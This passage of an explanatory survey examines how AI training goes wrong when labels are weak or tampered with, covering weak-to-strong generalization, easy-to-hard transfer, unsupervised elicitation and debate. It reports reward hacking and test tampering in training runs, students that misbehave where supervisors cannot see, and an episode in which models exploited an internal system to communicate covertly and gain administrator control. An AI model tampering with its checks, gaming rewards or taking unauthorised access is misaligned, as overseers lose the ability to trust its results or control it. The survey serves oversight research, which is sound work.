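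### Could training keep the model from ever trying it?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, so a model that never tampers during training cannot learn from it that tampering is rewarded. In the comments on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a defender of research on detecting tampering grants that relying on this might be enough to avoid the problem, but calls it a "fundamentally fragile strategy". Developers use reinforcement learning to find strategies that people would not have thought of, and it seems hard to search widely for those without also finding ways to tamper.

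A more optimistic commenter argues that good early training should keep a model from overwriting its reward, even if it explores widely. If the model does so anyway, some assumption about the training has failed, and the commenter thinks developers should shut the system down rather than make an adjustment and continue, which is a sensible policy if someone detects the overwriting.

Some arithmetic shows how rarely a model must tamper for the first argument to work. If it tampers with a fixed probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent attempts, the chance that it never does so is

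$$(1-p)^N$$

In *SimHack* (2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva recorded 325 training runs with over 19.3 million attempts in total, or about 59,000 per run. If the chance of tampering on each attempt were one in 10,000, a model would get through a run of that length without tampering only about 0.3% of the time. At one in a million, it would do so 94% of the time. The rate that Denison and colleagues found would produce about 80 cases of tampering in a single run. These figures are only a rough guide, because one success may not be enough for the habit to take hold and the chance of tampering changes as the model learns. Even so, whether tampering is rare enough depends on the number of attempts, which is large even in small experiments.

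The runs used small Qwen models on programming problems with known loopholes. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hardly cheated at first could discover the exploit and amplify it quickly, while one that cheated more at the outset could take longer to start cheating on half its attempts. The same starting model also behaved very differently depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. More attempts per problem meant more exploration, and cheating became widespread sooner. By choosing a better order, the researchers roughly doubled how long training could run before cheating took over. This is useful if training can stop in time, but it only delays the cheating.

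The best evidence for limiting exploration comes from *Countdown-Code*, where six of eight models never started cheating from reinforcement learning alone and clean examples kept a susceptible model from cheating. The GPT-OSS models that had read about exploits without learning to use them are further evidence. But these models were fairly small, and they could learn to solve the puzzle legitimately. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. Scalable oversight is most needed for hard tasks, so good behaviour on easy ones is limited reassurance.

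Developers can also limit exploration by removing opportunities to tamper, as the *Maco-RL* developers did when they restored the test files before scoring. This only works against exploits that someone has anticipated. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to outpace the company's ability to find and fix them. Rogero describes an episode at OpenAI in which models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed only when the system crashed. It patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero does not report that the models altered their own rewards, so the episode is evidence about access and persistence more than about false labels, but it makes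 it hard to believe that a developer can list every exploit in advance.

Another option is to accept that the model will find exploits and try to change what it learns from them. In "inoculation prompting", the experimenter tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, then drops the instruction. Khalifa and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, though honest performance suffered early in training and only partly recovered. The labels remain as false as before, so an experimenter who used them to decide which training method worked best would still get the wrong answer.

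The remaining hope is that a model can learn good habits early, from cases people can label with confidence, and keep them when it later meets labels it could corrupt. The defender of detection research accepts that this might work but notes that the model may not be very capable when it learns these habits. It would then have to keep them through a great deal of reinforcement learning that makes it more capable and repeatedly offers rewards for abandoning them.

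## Training a strong model on weak labels

How much harm a wrong label does depends on what the model learns from it. The best-known attempt to measure this is the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues, in which labels are wrong because the small model that produced them often could not answer the question, not because anyone tampered with them. For a language task, the researchers split a dataset in half, keeping related questions in the same half. They trained the small model on the first half with correct labels, then used it to label the second half for a much larger student model. These labels were probabilities, so one might be 70% "yes". The researchers then scored the student on new questions with correct labels.

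All the models came from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned them into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best next move. The third task was reward modelling, in which a model reads a conversation and two possible replies and predicts which reply human raters preferred. RLHF uses such predictions as its reward, so this task is the closest to how developers train assistants.

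| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful simple remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | Bootstrapping: clear gains, especially for larger students |
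| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without labels: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess. Some of the large chess students did worse after training on very weak labels than with no training on puzzles. Bootstrapping, in which the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one, helped with chess but did little for language questions and nothing for reward modelling. The reward modelling result is the most discouraging, because a student with a PGR of 0.1 is barely better than the small model that taught it.

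### The confidence loss

The remedy that worked so well on language questions lets the student disagree with its labels. Training normally minimizes the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's prediction and the label, a quantity that grows as the two move apart. Burns and colleagues added a second term:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

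Here $f(x)$ is the probability of "yes" the student gives for question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's answer as a hard label, 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch of questions counted as "yes", which matches their balanced datasets. The weight $\alpha$ rose from 0 to its maximum, 0.75 for the largest students, over the first fifth of training.

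The formula is equivalent to training on a mixture of the weak label and the student's rounded answer. Suppose that the weak label is 0.3, the student's prediction is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes" even though the weak label favours "no". But if the student had already learned to copy its supervisor and predicted 0.3, the target would be 0.075, and training would entrench the copied answer, because the loss strengthens whichever answer the student currently predicts.

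On many of the language datasets, this method recovered nearly all of the performance gap, even with the smallest supervisors. It made the smaller students slightly worse, and its balancing step is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

### Do students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels should reproduce its supervisor exactly, which would make PGR 0. These students trained briefly on limited data but still learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the gap between the two models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On language questions with a wide gap, using the correct labels to choose the best stopping point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with using the weak labels. With the confidence loss, the difference was only about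 0.05, which suggests that the loss reduces copying.

Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must share at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not easily fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They doubt that this would hold for human supervisors' errors, because pretraining on human writing teaches a model much more about people's mistakes than about a small model's.

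To see what happens when copying is easy, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's label and asking the student for its own view. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. This test is extreme because the added sentence reveals the label on every question, so the student can ignore the question itself. A trace of tampering reveals the label only on the tampered cases.

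The ease of copying is one of two main differences that Burns and colleagues list between their experiment and supervising superhuman models. The other is that their students may already have seen the answers in pretraining, since simple science questions like those in the tests probably appear online. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model if no human wrote it down. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, label photographs for newer vision models that had never trained on labelled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The better of two students reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the task's answers during pretraining.

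### A supervisor that nobody interferes with

Neither difference concerns errors that the student causes. The small model finishes labelling before the student's training begins and is never shown the student's output. In the earlier notation, R − R* is fixed for every question from the start. The student may learn to predict it but cannot make a correct label false, so none of the small model's mistakes come from tampering. The growth in tampering over ten rounds of training in the worked example could not happen here.

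Low confidence can also help identify the supervisor's mistakes, but it may not help identify tampered labels. Burns and colleagues found that their weak models were usually well calibrated, meaning that labels with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. They tried keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels, which helped when labels were only about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. A supervisor looking at the results of an edited test has no reason to doubt them, so filtering by confidence would keep the tampered labels and throw out honest ones.

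Tampering might still have entered through the reward modelling data. Its "correct" labels are the choices of human raters who compared replies, some of which may have come from AI models. If a rater chose a reply because it was flattering, a student that predicts this choice is marked correct. The student did not cause the rater's error, but a high score would not reveal it.

If tampering is set aside, the experiments still support the claim that a capable model that already has the relevant knowledge can often do better than the labels it trains on. They are directly relevant when people label material the model did not help produce, such as an archive of old documents. They also show that honest errors alone are enough to make ordinary training fail at reward modelling, so a developer would still have that problem after securing every label against tampering.

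The experiments provide much less evidence about a reward model in use. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the student predicted raters' choices, and did not train an assistant against its predictions. They list that training as future work. Once it began, the assistant would start to benefit from finding answers that the reward model wrongly approves.

### When the supervisor's verdict is more prominent than the truth

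A pretrained model may represent both whether a statement is true and how its supervisor will label it. The confidence loss should help if the truth is more prominent. This is plausible for the language questions, because few people write about how a small language model would answer them. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that the supervisor's label is very likely to be more prominent in a model pretrained on human text, which is full of human opinions, and in a model trained to predict measurements that are often tampered with. The confidence loss would then make the student more confident about how its supervisor will label a statement.

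Requiring consistency does not solve this. A consistent model that gives a statement a 90% chance of being true gives its negation 10%. Random guesses would often fail this check, but someone who believes a common myth would pass it, because they would also deny the myth's negation. Likewise, a model that detects an edited test script can confidently and consistently predict that the program will pass and that it will not fail, even though the program may be broken.

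The confidence loss can reinforce a tampered label. Suppose that tampering produces a label of 1 and the student, having learned what the edited script does, predicts 0.9. The label and the student's rounded prediction are then both 1, so both terms of the loss push the student towards 1, whether or not the program works.

The balancing step might offer some protection. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, half were truly positive, but tampering raised the share of positive labels to 70%. A developer who knew the true share could limit the student's positive answers to half. The student would then have to reject some cases with positive labels, though not necessarily the tampered ones. For unbalanced data, however, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the weak supervisor's predictions, which would give 70% here.

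The test that put the supervisor's verdict into every question is the best available evidence for the prominence argument. Once the verdict was easy to read, nearly all of the benefit of the confidence loss disappeared. The post also notes that Burns and colleagues found no method that worked reliably across tasks, and takes this as some evidence that no robust general method exists. This evidence seems weaker, because they presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not fully tune all of them.

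There is also evidence that a student retains information about the correct answers when it trains on bad labels. The researchers used correct labels to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a full model trained on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. But the researchers needed correct labels to find those answers and could not have found them from confidence alone.

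### Misbehaviour where the supervisor is ignorant

A student can also do well on average and misbehave mainly on cases its supervisor does not understand. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* by giving some students conflicting goals. All students learned from weak labels on about 4,000 pairs of replies to prefer the harmless one, and some had a second goal, which took one of two forms. In one, training pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In the other, the student learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

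The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer for a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then looked at the pairs that a student got right with one goal and wrong with two, and calculated what they call a deception score:

$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model does not}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

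If the second goal makes a student lose 100 pairs, and only the strong model can judge 30 of them correctly, the score is 0.3. In the reward modelling experiments, scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. The score rose as the gap between the models widened. Later tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

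A student can get a positive score without deceiving, so Yang and colleagues are too quick to treat any positive score as a sign of deception. If 30% of all pairs are known only to the strong model, a student that lost pairs at random would score 0.3. They partly address this by showing that, with the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of such pairs. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

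A simpler explanation is that where the supervisor lacks knowledge, its labels are low-confidence or wrong, so a second goal can easily outweigh them, whether or not the student has learned anything about what the supervisor knows. When the researchers trained the student on only the supervisor's correct and confident labels, the score did not fall, which counts against wrong labels as the whole cause. But the filter also removes most examples of the kind the supervisor lacks knowledge about, so few labels remain to counter the second goal on those cases.

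Students with only one goal showed a similar pattern when the researchers compared them with students trained on correct labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate deception from the effect of wrong labels alone in that comparison. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced the score somewhat. Each result comes from a single run because of the cost.

These students did not tamper with anything, since their labels were fixed in advance and the researchers supplied the conflicting goal. The experiment still shows that average scores can mislead. Some students with conflicting goals were more accurate than their supervisors, so a positive PGR can hide a cluster of failures that the supervisor could not see.

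### Which errors does a student inherit?

Theorists have studied which of a supervisor's errors the student learns. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing explanations for why students avoid some errors rely on the student's greater capacity, on regularization (constraints that discourage it from fitting every detail) or on stopping training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small neural network and found that with plentiful data the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but can get worse if training continues. The falling accuracy in the reward modelling runs fits this account.

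Another line of work links the student's improvement to its "misfit", the extent to which it disagrees with its labels after training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024, as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a residual term. A student that learns to predict tampering well enough to match every label has a misfit of 0, so the result promises no improvement. The paper also criticizes such analyses for often assuming that the student is able to represent the true answer, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

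*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear regression and finds a sharp division. The student copies the supervisor's error in full on the patterns it learns and suppresses it on the rest. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use a similar division to show that two equally accurate supervisors can be worth very different amounts to the same student. In the simplest case, they study a student that finds the best fit its features allow, and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth:

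$$\text{supervisor error} = a + b, \qquad \text{student error} = A + a$$

Here $a$ comes from the part of the supervisor's mistakes that the student can represent, $b$ comes from the part it cannot, and $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. In one of their examples, two supervisors with an error of 5 lead to student errors of 3 and 6. The formula gives these figures if, for instance, $A$ is 2 and the student inherits 1 unit of error in the first case and 4 in the second.

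A capable student can easily represent an edited line in a test script, so a label error caused by that edit belongs in $a$. The student would inherit the error in full, as in the earlier example of tampering that leaves a visible trace. This argument goes beyond what Li and Cai prove, since their results cover linear learners and their experiments use only synthetic data. They note that ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network breaks their assumptions. Their analysis also does not cover cases where the student's own behaviour changes the supervisor's errors.

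Results can be worse when the supervisor labels cases that differ from its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. With 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. The cause was unfamiliar data rather than tampering, but a supervisor that learns from intact tests and then reads edited ones faces a comparable change.

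Jeon and colleagues improve results by training several weak supervisors and learning how much weight to give each. The student starts with cases where all the supervisors agree, and usually ends up giving the most weight to the best supervisor. Starting with agreement is sensible when the supervisors make errors independently, but not when they all read the same edited file.

More unlabelled data would not show which supervisors to trust. Li and Cai construct two situations in which every supervisor gives the same answers to the same inputs, but the correct answers differ. A student trained on one supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Only correct labels can distinguish the situations, and sometimes a few are enough.

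Those correct labels have to cover some cases that involve tampering. If tampering affects one case in 1,000 and a developer checks 500 cases at random, there is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them involves tampering. If the developer can get correct labels only where tampering is impossible, none of the labeled cases will involve tampering, however many the developer collects.

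## Training on easy examples or without labels

Developers who distrust their labels can train only on easy cases, or use no outside labels and draw on what the model already knows, which researchers call unsupervised elicitation. Both approaches avoid training on people's mistakes about hard questions, but it is less clear that either avoids tampering.

### How far easy training carries

Hase and colleagues tested the first approach in 2024, mainly on a Llama 2 model that is now several generations old. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six used human standards: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. For the seventh, they trained small models on increasing amounts of data and counted a question as hard if these models gave the correct answer a low probability on average.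 Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but the Llama model did worse on harder questions by all seven.

Hase and colleagues used only a few examples for training, either putting up to ten solved ones in the model's prompt or using 160 to fine-tune the model or fit a simple classifier to its activations. In the prompt, easy examples produced 70% to 100% as much improvement on hard questions as hard examples did. The researchers suggest that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, whatever the difficulty of the question, rather than teaching it new skills.

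Easy examples could be the better choice. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones, a classifier trained on the easy set did better on college science questions than one trained on the hard set. But the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the examples were placed in the prompt, using 8th-grade questions gave 74% of the possible improvement on college questions, while using 3rd-grade questions gave 57%. The researchers could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

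Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less optimistic conclusion by measuring difficulty differently. They collected existing test results for more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and applied item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. The version they used assumes that

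$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one that is two units more able has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine.

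Training helped mostly on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle of the range onwards. When the difficulty gap was large, training sometimes left a model worse than before. The pattern varied, and on one set of mathematical word problems Qwen models showed moderate transfer while Llama models showed hardly any.

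The two studies conflict less than it seems. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty poorly predicted what models find hard. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. A set of questions that people find easy therefore probably includes many that models find hard, which would make transfer look better in the earlier study. The studies also differed in how their models had been trained beforehand. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so a few more examples may have had little ability left to draw out. Their hardest group may also contain questions with wrong answers in the key, since even the best models would appear to fail those.

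The human measures seem more relevant to oversight, because developers will choose training cases based on what people can label. But the later study is a good reason not to assume that success on slightly harder questions will extend to much harder ones.

### Easy cases can still involve tampering

In both studies, the questions had fixed answers that no model could tamper with. But in practice, even easy cases can have tampered labels, as some of Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles did.

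A developer therefore needs a trusted set of cases in which tampering is ruled out. Benchmarks for detecting tampering provide such a set. The trusted cases can be easy ones if people check the outcomes themselves instead of relying on the usual measurements. But a clean training set leaves another problem, because cases vary in two ways.

| | No tampering | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | The trusted training cases | The label is false, though a person could check the outcome |
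| Hard to judge | The cases on which Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues tested transfer | The label is false and few people could tell |

In a trusted set of coding tasks, a program works if and only if it passes its tests. A model trained on these tasks could learn to predict either whether the program works or whether it will pass the tests, and both rules would fit the labels perfectly. Testing the model on harder tasks where the tests are still accurate would not reveal which rule it had learned, because the rules disagree only when the test results don't match whether the program works.

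A model can therefore generalize perfectly from easy cases to hard ones and still approve every tampered case. If 5% of real cases involved tampering, a model that predicted test results perfectly would be 95% accurate, but its errors would all be tampered cases, which the developer most wanted to catch.

### When the training cases fit more than one rule

Two experiments from 2023 were designed to test models on cases where rules that had agreed in training gave different answers. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second. The model had to choose which of two replies followed an instruction better, so guessing would score 50%.

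Some pairs differed only in subject, format or difficulty, and models often transferred well between them. A Llama model trained on Python problems was 84% accurate on questions about American history, and one trained on easy visual puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones. For other pairs, the researchers wrote test cases in which the reply that follows the instruction is not the one a helpful person would write, although in ordinary training data the two are usually the same. One simplified example asks for an animal that barks and tells the responder not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. In such cases, models often preferred the disobedient reply.

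The good results were therefore misleading about what the models had learned. Across all the test sets, the trained Llama model was right on only 66% of examples, but agreed on 70% with a simple rule that picked whichever reply was more probable as text. Larger models did better on pairs that differed in subject or difficulty, but on average did no better on the traps.

Clymer and colleagues then made a benchmark from 15 of the pairs and compared several training methods. The best one, which used the model's internal activations, scored near or below chance on six pairs. This shows that some failures are hard to fix by changing the training method alone. Six out of 15 is not an estimate of how often generalization fails, because the researchers chose these pairs for the benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them.

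A few examples from the test distribution often fixed the problem. Replacing six of 650 training examples completely changed the result for many pairs, including one that tested whether the model would echo a user's views. This suggests that a handful of verified cases of tampering could help more than thousands of additional easy cases. But adding examples from the test distribution did not always work. One model that had learned to prefer short replies still preferred them when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones.

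Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by reading a model's activations instead of its answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. For sums, the mistake was to accept an answer only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On the training questions, a probe could succeed by tracking either the truth or the answer the model was about to output, but on Bob's questions only tracking the truth would work.

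They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the researchers changed only the name, not the difficulty, the figure was 89%. A separate detector, which flagged activations unlike those on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

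These probes transferred from honest cases to dishonest ones, as training on trusted cases requires. However, fine-tuning had explicitly taught the models the right answers in Alice's contexts, whereas a coding model trained only on test results would not have been taught whether its programs worked. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues proposed using the earliest layer that performed nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. Without correct labels for dishonest cases, a developer could apply this rule but could not check that it had worked.

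They also tried probes that needed almost no labels. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive confident, opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions alone, but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's questions. Another unsupervised method fell from 54% to 36% with the same change. Both methods did worse with the additional cases, even though being able to learn from every case is supposed to be the advantage of doing without labels.

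### Letting the model label its own data

A newer method makes a model generate all the training labels itself. Jiaxin Wen, who also led the 2024 study in which RLHF taught a model to mislead evaluators, described it with other researchers, mostly at Anthropic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that make sense together, according to a model that has had only pretraining. The score for a set of labels is

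$$U = \alpha P - I$$

$P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. To calculate it, the method hides each label in turn, shows the model the rest, and sums the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of $P$ and $I$.

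Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may be one it has already labelled, and asks the model for the most likely label given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
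4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ drops as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its first guesses. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when $T$ is 10, but only 8% when $T$ is 2. After the search, developers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

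The results were good enough that the researchers reran the experiment with the correct labels removed from the data, to make sure none had leaked in. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on correct labels. For judging solutions to math word problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM scored 68.0%, while training on individual people's judgments scored 65.5%. The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, although that score came from another reward model.

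ICM can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

Like the confidence loss, ICM could also favour the wrong concept if that concept comes more naturally to the model, which is more worrying for tampering. Labels for whether programs will pass their tests, whether or not the tests have been edited, are consistent and easy to predict from one another, so the model could approve broken programs even if nobody had corrupted a label.

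Training without human labels removes some opportunities for tampering, since there is no rater to flatter during labeling. But an assistant trained against the resulting reward model can still exploit that model's mistakes.

### When another feature is easier to find than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on less convenient data. They used Llama 3.1 base models and compared several kinds of prompting with probes trained with or without labels. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on a very simple labelled dataset of number comparisons. For prompting, they used a relative of ICM that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels examples and then uses those labels in its next prompt. Earlier work had found that this method produced labels about as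 accurate as ICM's.

In the first set of tests, the model had to decide which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers then added a misleading feature to one solution, chosen at random, so the feature gave no information about which solution was correct.

| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
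| One solution has unusual punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The professor's opinion probably did the most damage because it was the most prominent feature to the model. It is also the closest of the three to tampering, since flattery and false endorsements make a wrong answer look approved. A method that is robust to odd punctuation may still fail when a wrong answer is endorsed.

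The next test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the researchers asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels correctly tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. But when they asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still tracked political leaning. The only exceptions were combinations of many unsupervised probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations. Similarly, for online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the question was about sexual explicitness. Changing the question therefore does not reliably change what these methods find.

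Rare misbehaviour caused a different problem. The researchers took sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware, and tested whether each method ranked the malicious sequences as more suspicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The proportion of safe sequences could not affect this probe, because the researchers had trained it only on the simple comparisons.

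This is the best result for easy training on anything resembling tampering, and it is striking that a probe trained on comparing numbers could recognize malicious commands at all. But the result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so the probe could have separated them partly by detecting which model wrote the commands. The gap in results between the two model sizes also means that a developer could not assume the method would work on another model.

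Compared with training on a balanced set, two unsupervised probes did as well or better on the mathematics problems when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every solution was right. Unfortunately, a developer who suspects that tampering is rare is closer to the second case, because almost all of their unlabelled data is honest.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and give extreme scores only to the mathematics. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% if the two kinds of statement received the same range of scores. It was below 60% for every method without access to correct labels for these cases. Tampering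 can also make a question unanswerable, for instance by destroying the only footage of what happened, and a method that is this confident about opinions may be just as confident when the evidence is missing.

The researchers tried two remedies. One combined many unsupervised probes, and the other trained a single probe on easy labels and unlabelled hard cases together. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. In real use, developers could miss failures like these because they turn to such methods when they have no correct labels to check them against.

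The study did not cover methods that fine-tune the whole model, including fine-tuning on ICM's labels or with the confidence loss, and these might do better. It also left out scheming models, which might interfere with attempts to find out what they know. The misleading features in these datasets stayed the same whatever method the researchers used, whereas a model that tampers could adapt to the method.

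## Judges helped by debate and critique

Developers can try to improve bad labels, rather than work around them, by giving the judge help from AI. The usual method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Developers hope that a false answer will be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

### A debate trial from start to finish

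Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known solutions, which makes the steps easy to follow:

1. The researchers pick a story and two suspects, the culprit and an innocent person whom many readers had suspected.
2. They assign one suspect to each of two AI debaters, which must argue that this suspect is guilty. Both debaters can draw on the whole story.
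3. The debaters take turns describing the case, making their accusations and rebutting each other, for six speeches in total.
4. A judge who has not read the story reads the speeches and names the culprit.
5. The researchers compare the judge's choice with the story's solution.

This judge lacks information. In other trials, the judge can see everything but is less capable than the debaters, such as when a small model must decide whether a larger model's program is correct.

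Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In early versions, experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did worse under this kind of consultancy than under debate, and that human consultants often caused errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge can reach 75% accuracy by always believing it, so this baseline is much harder to beat.

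In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found weak effects or none when AI judges could see the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge, not from better checking. Results still vary with the judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance.

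### When a critic improves the label

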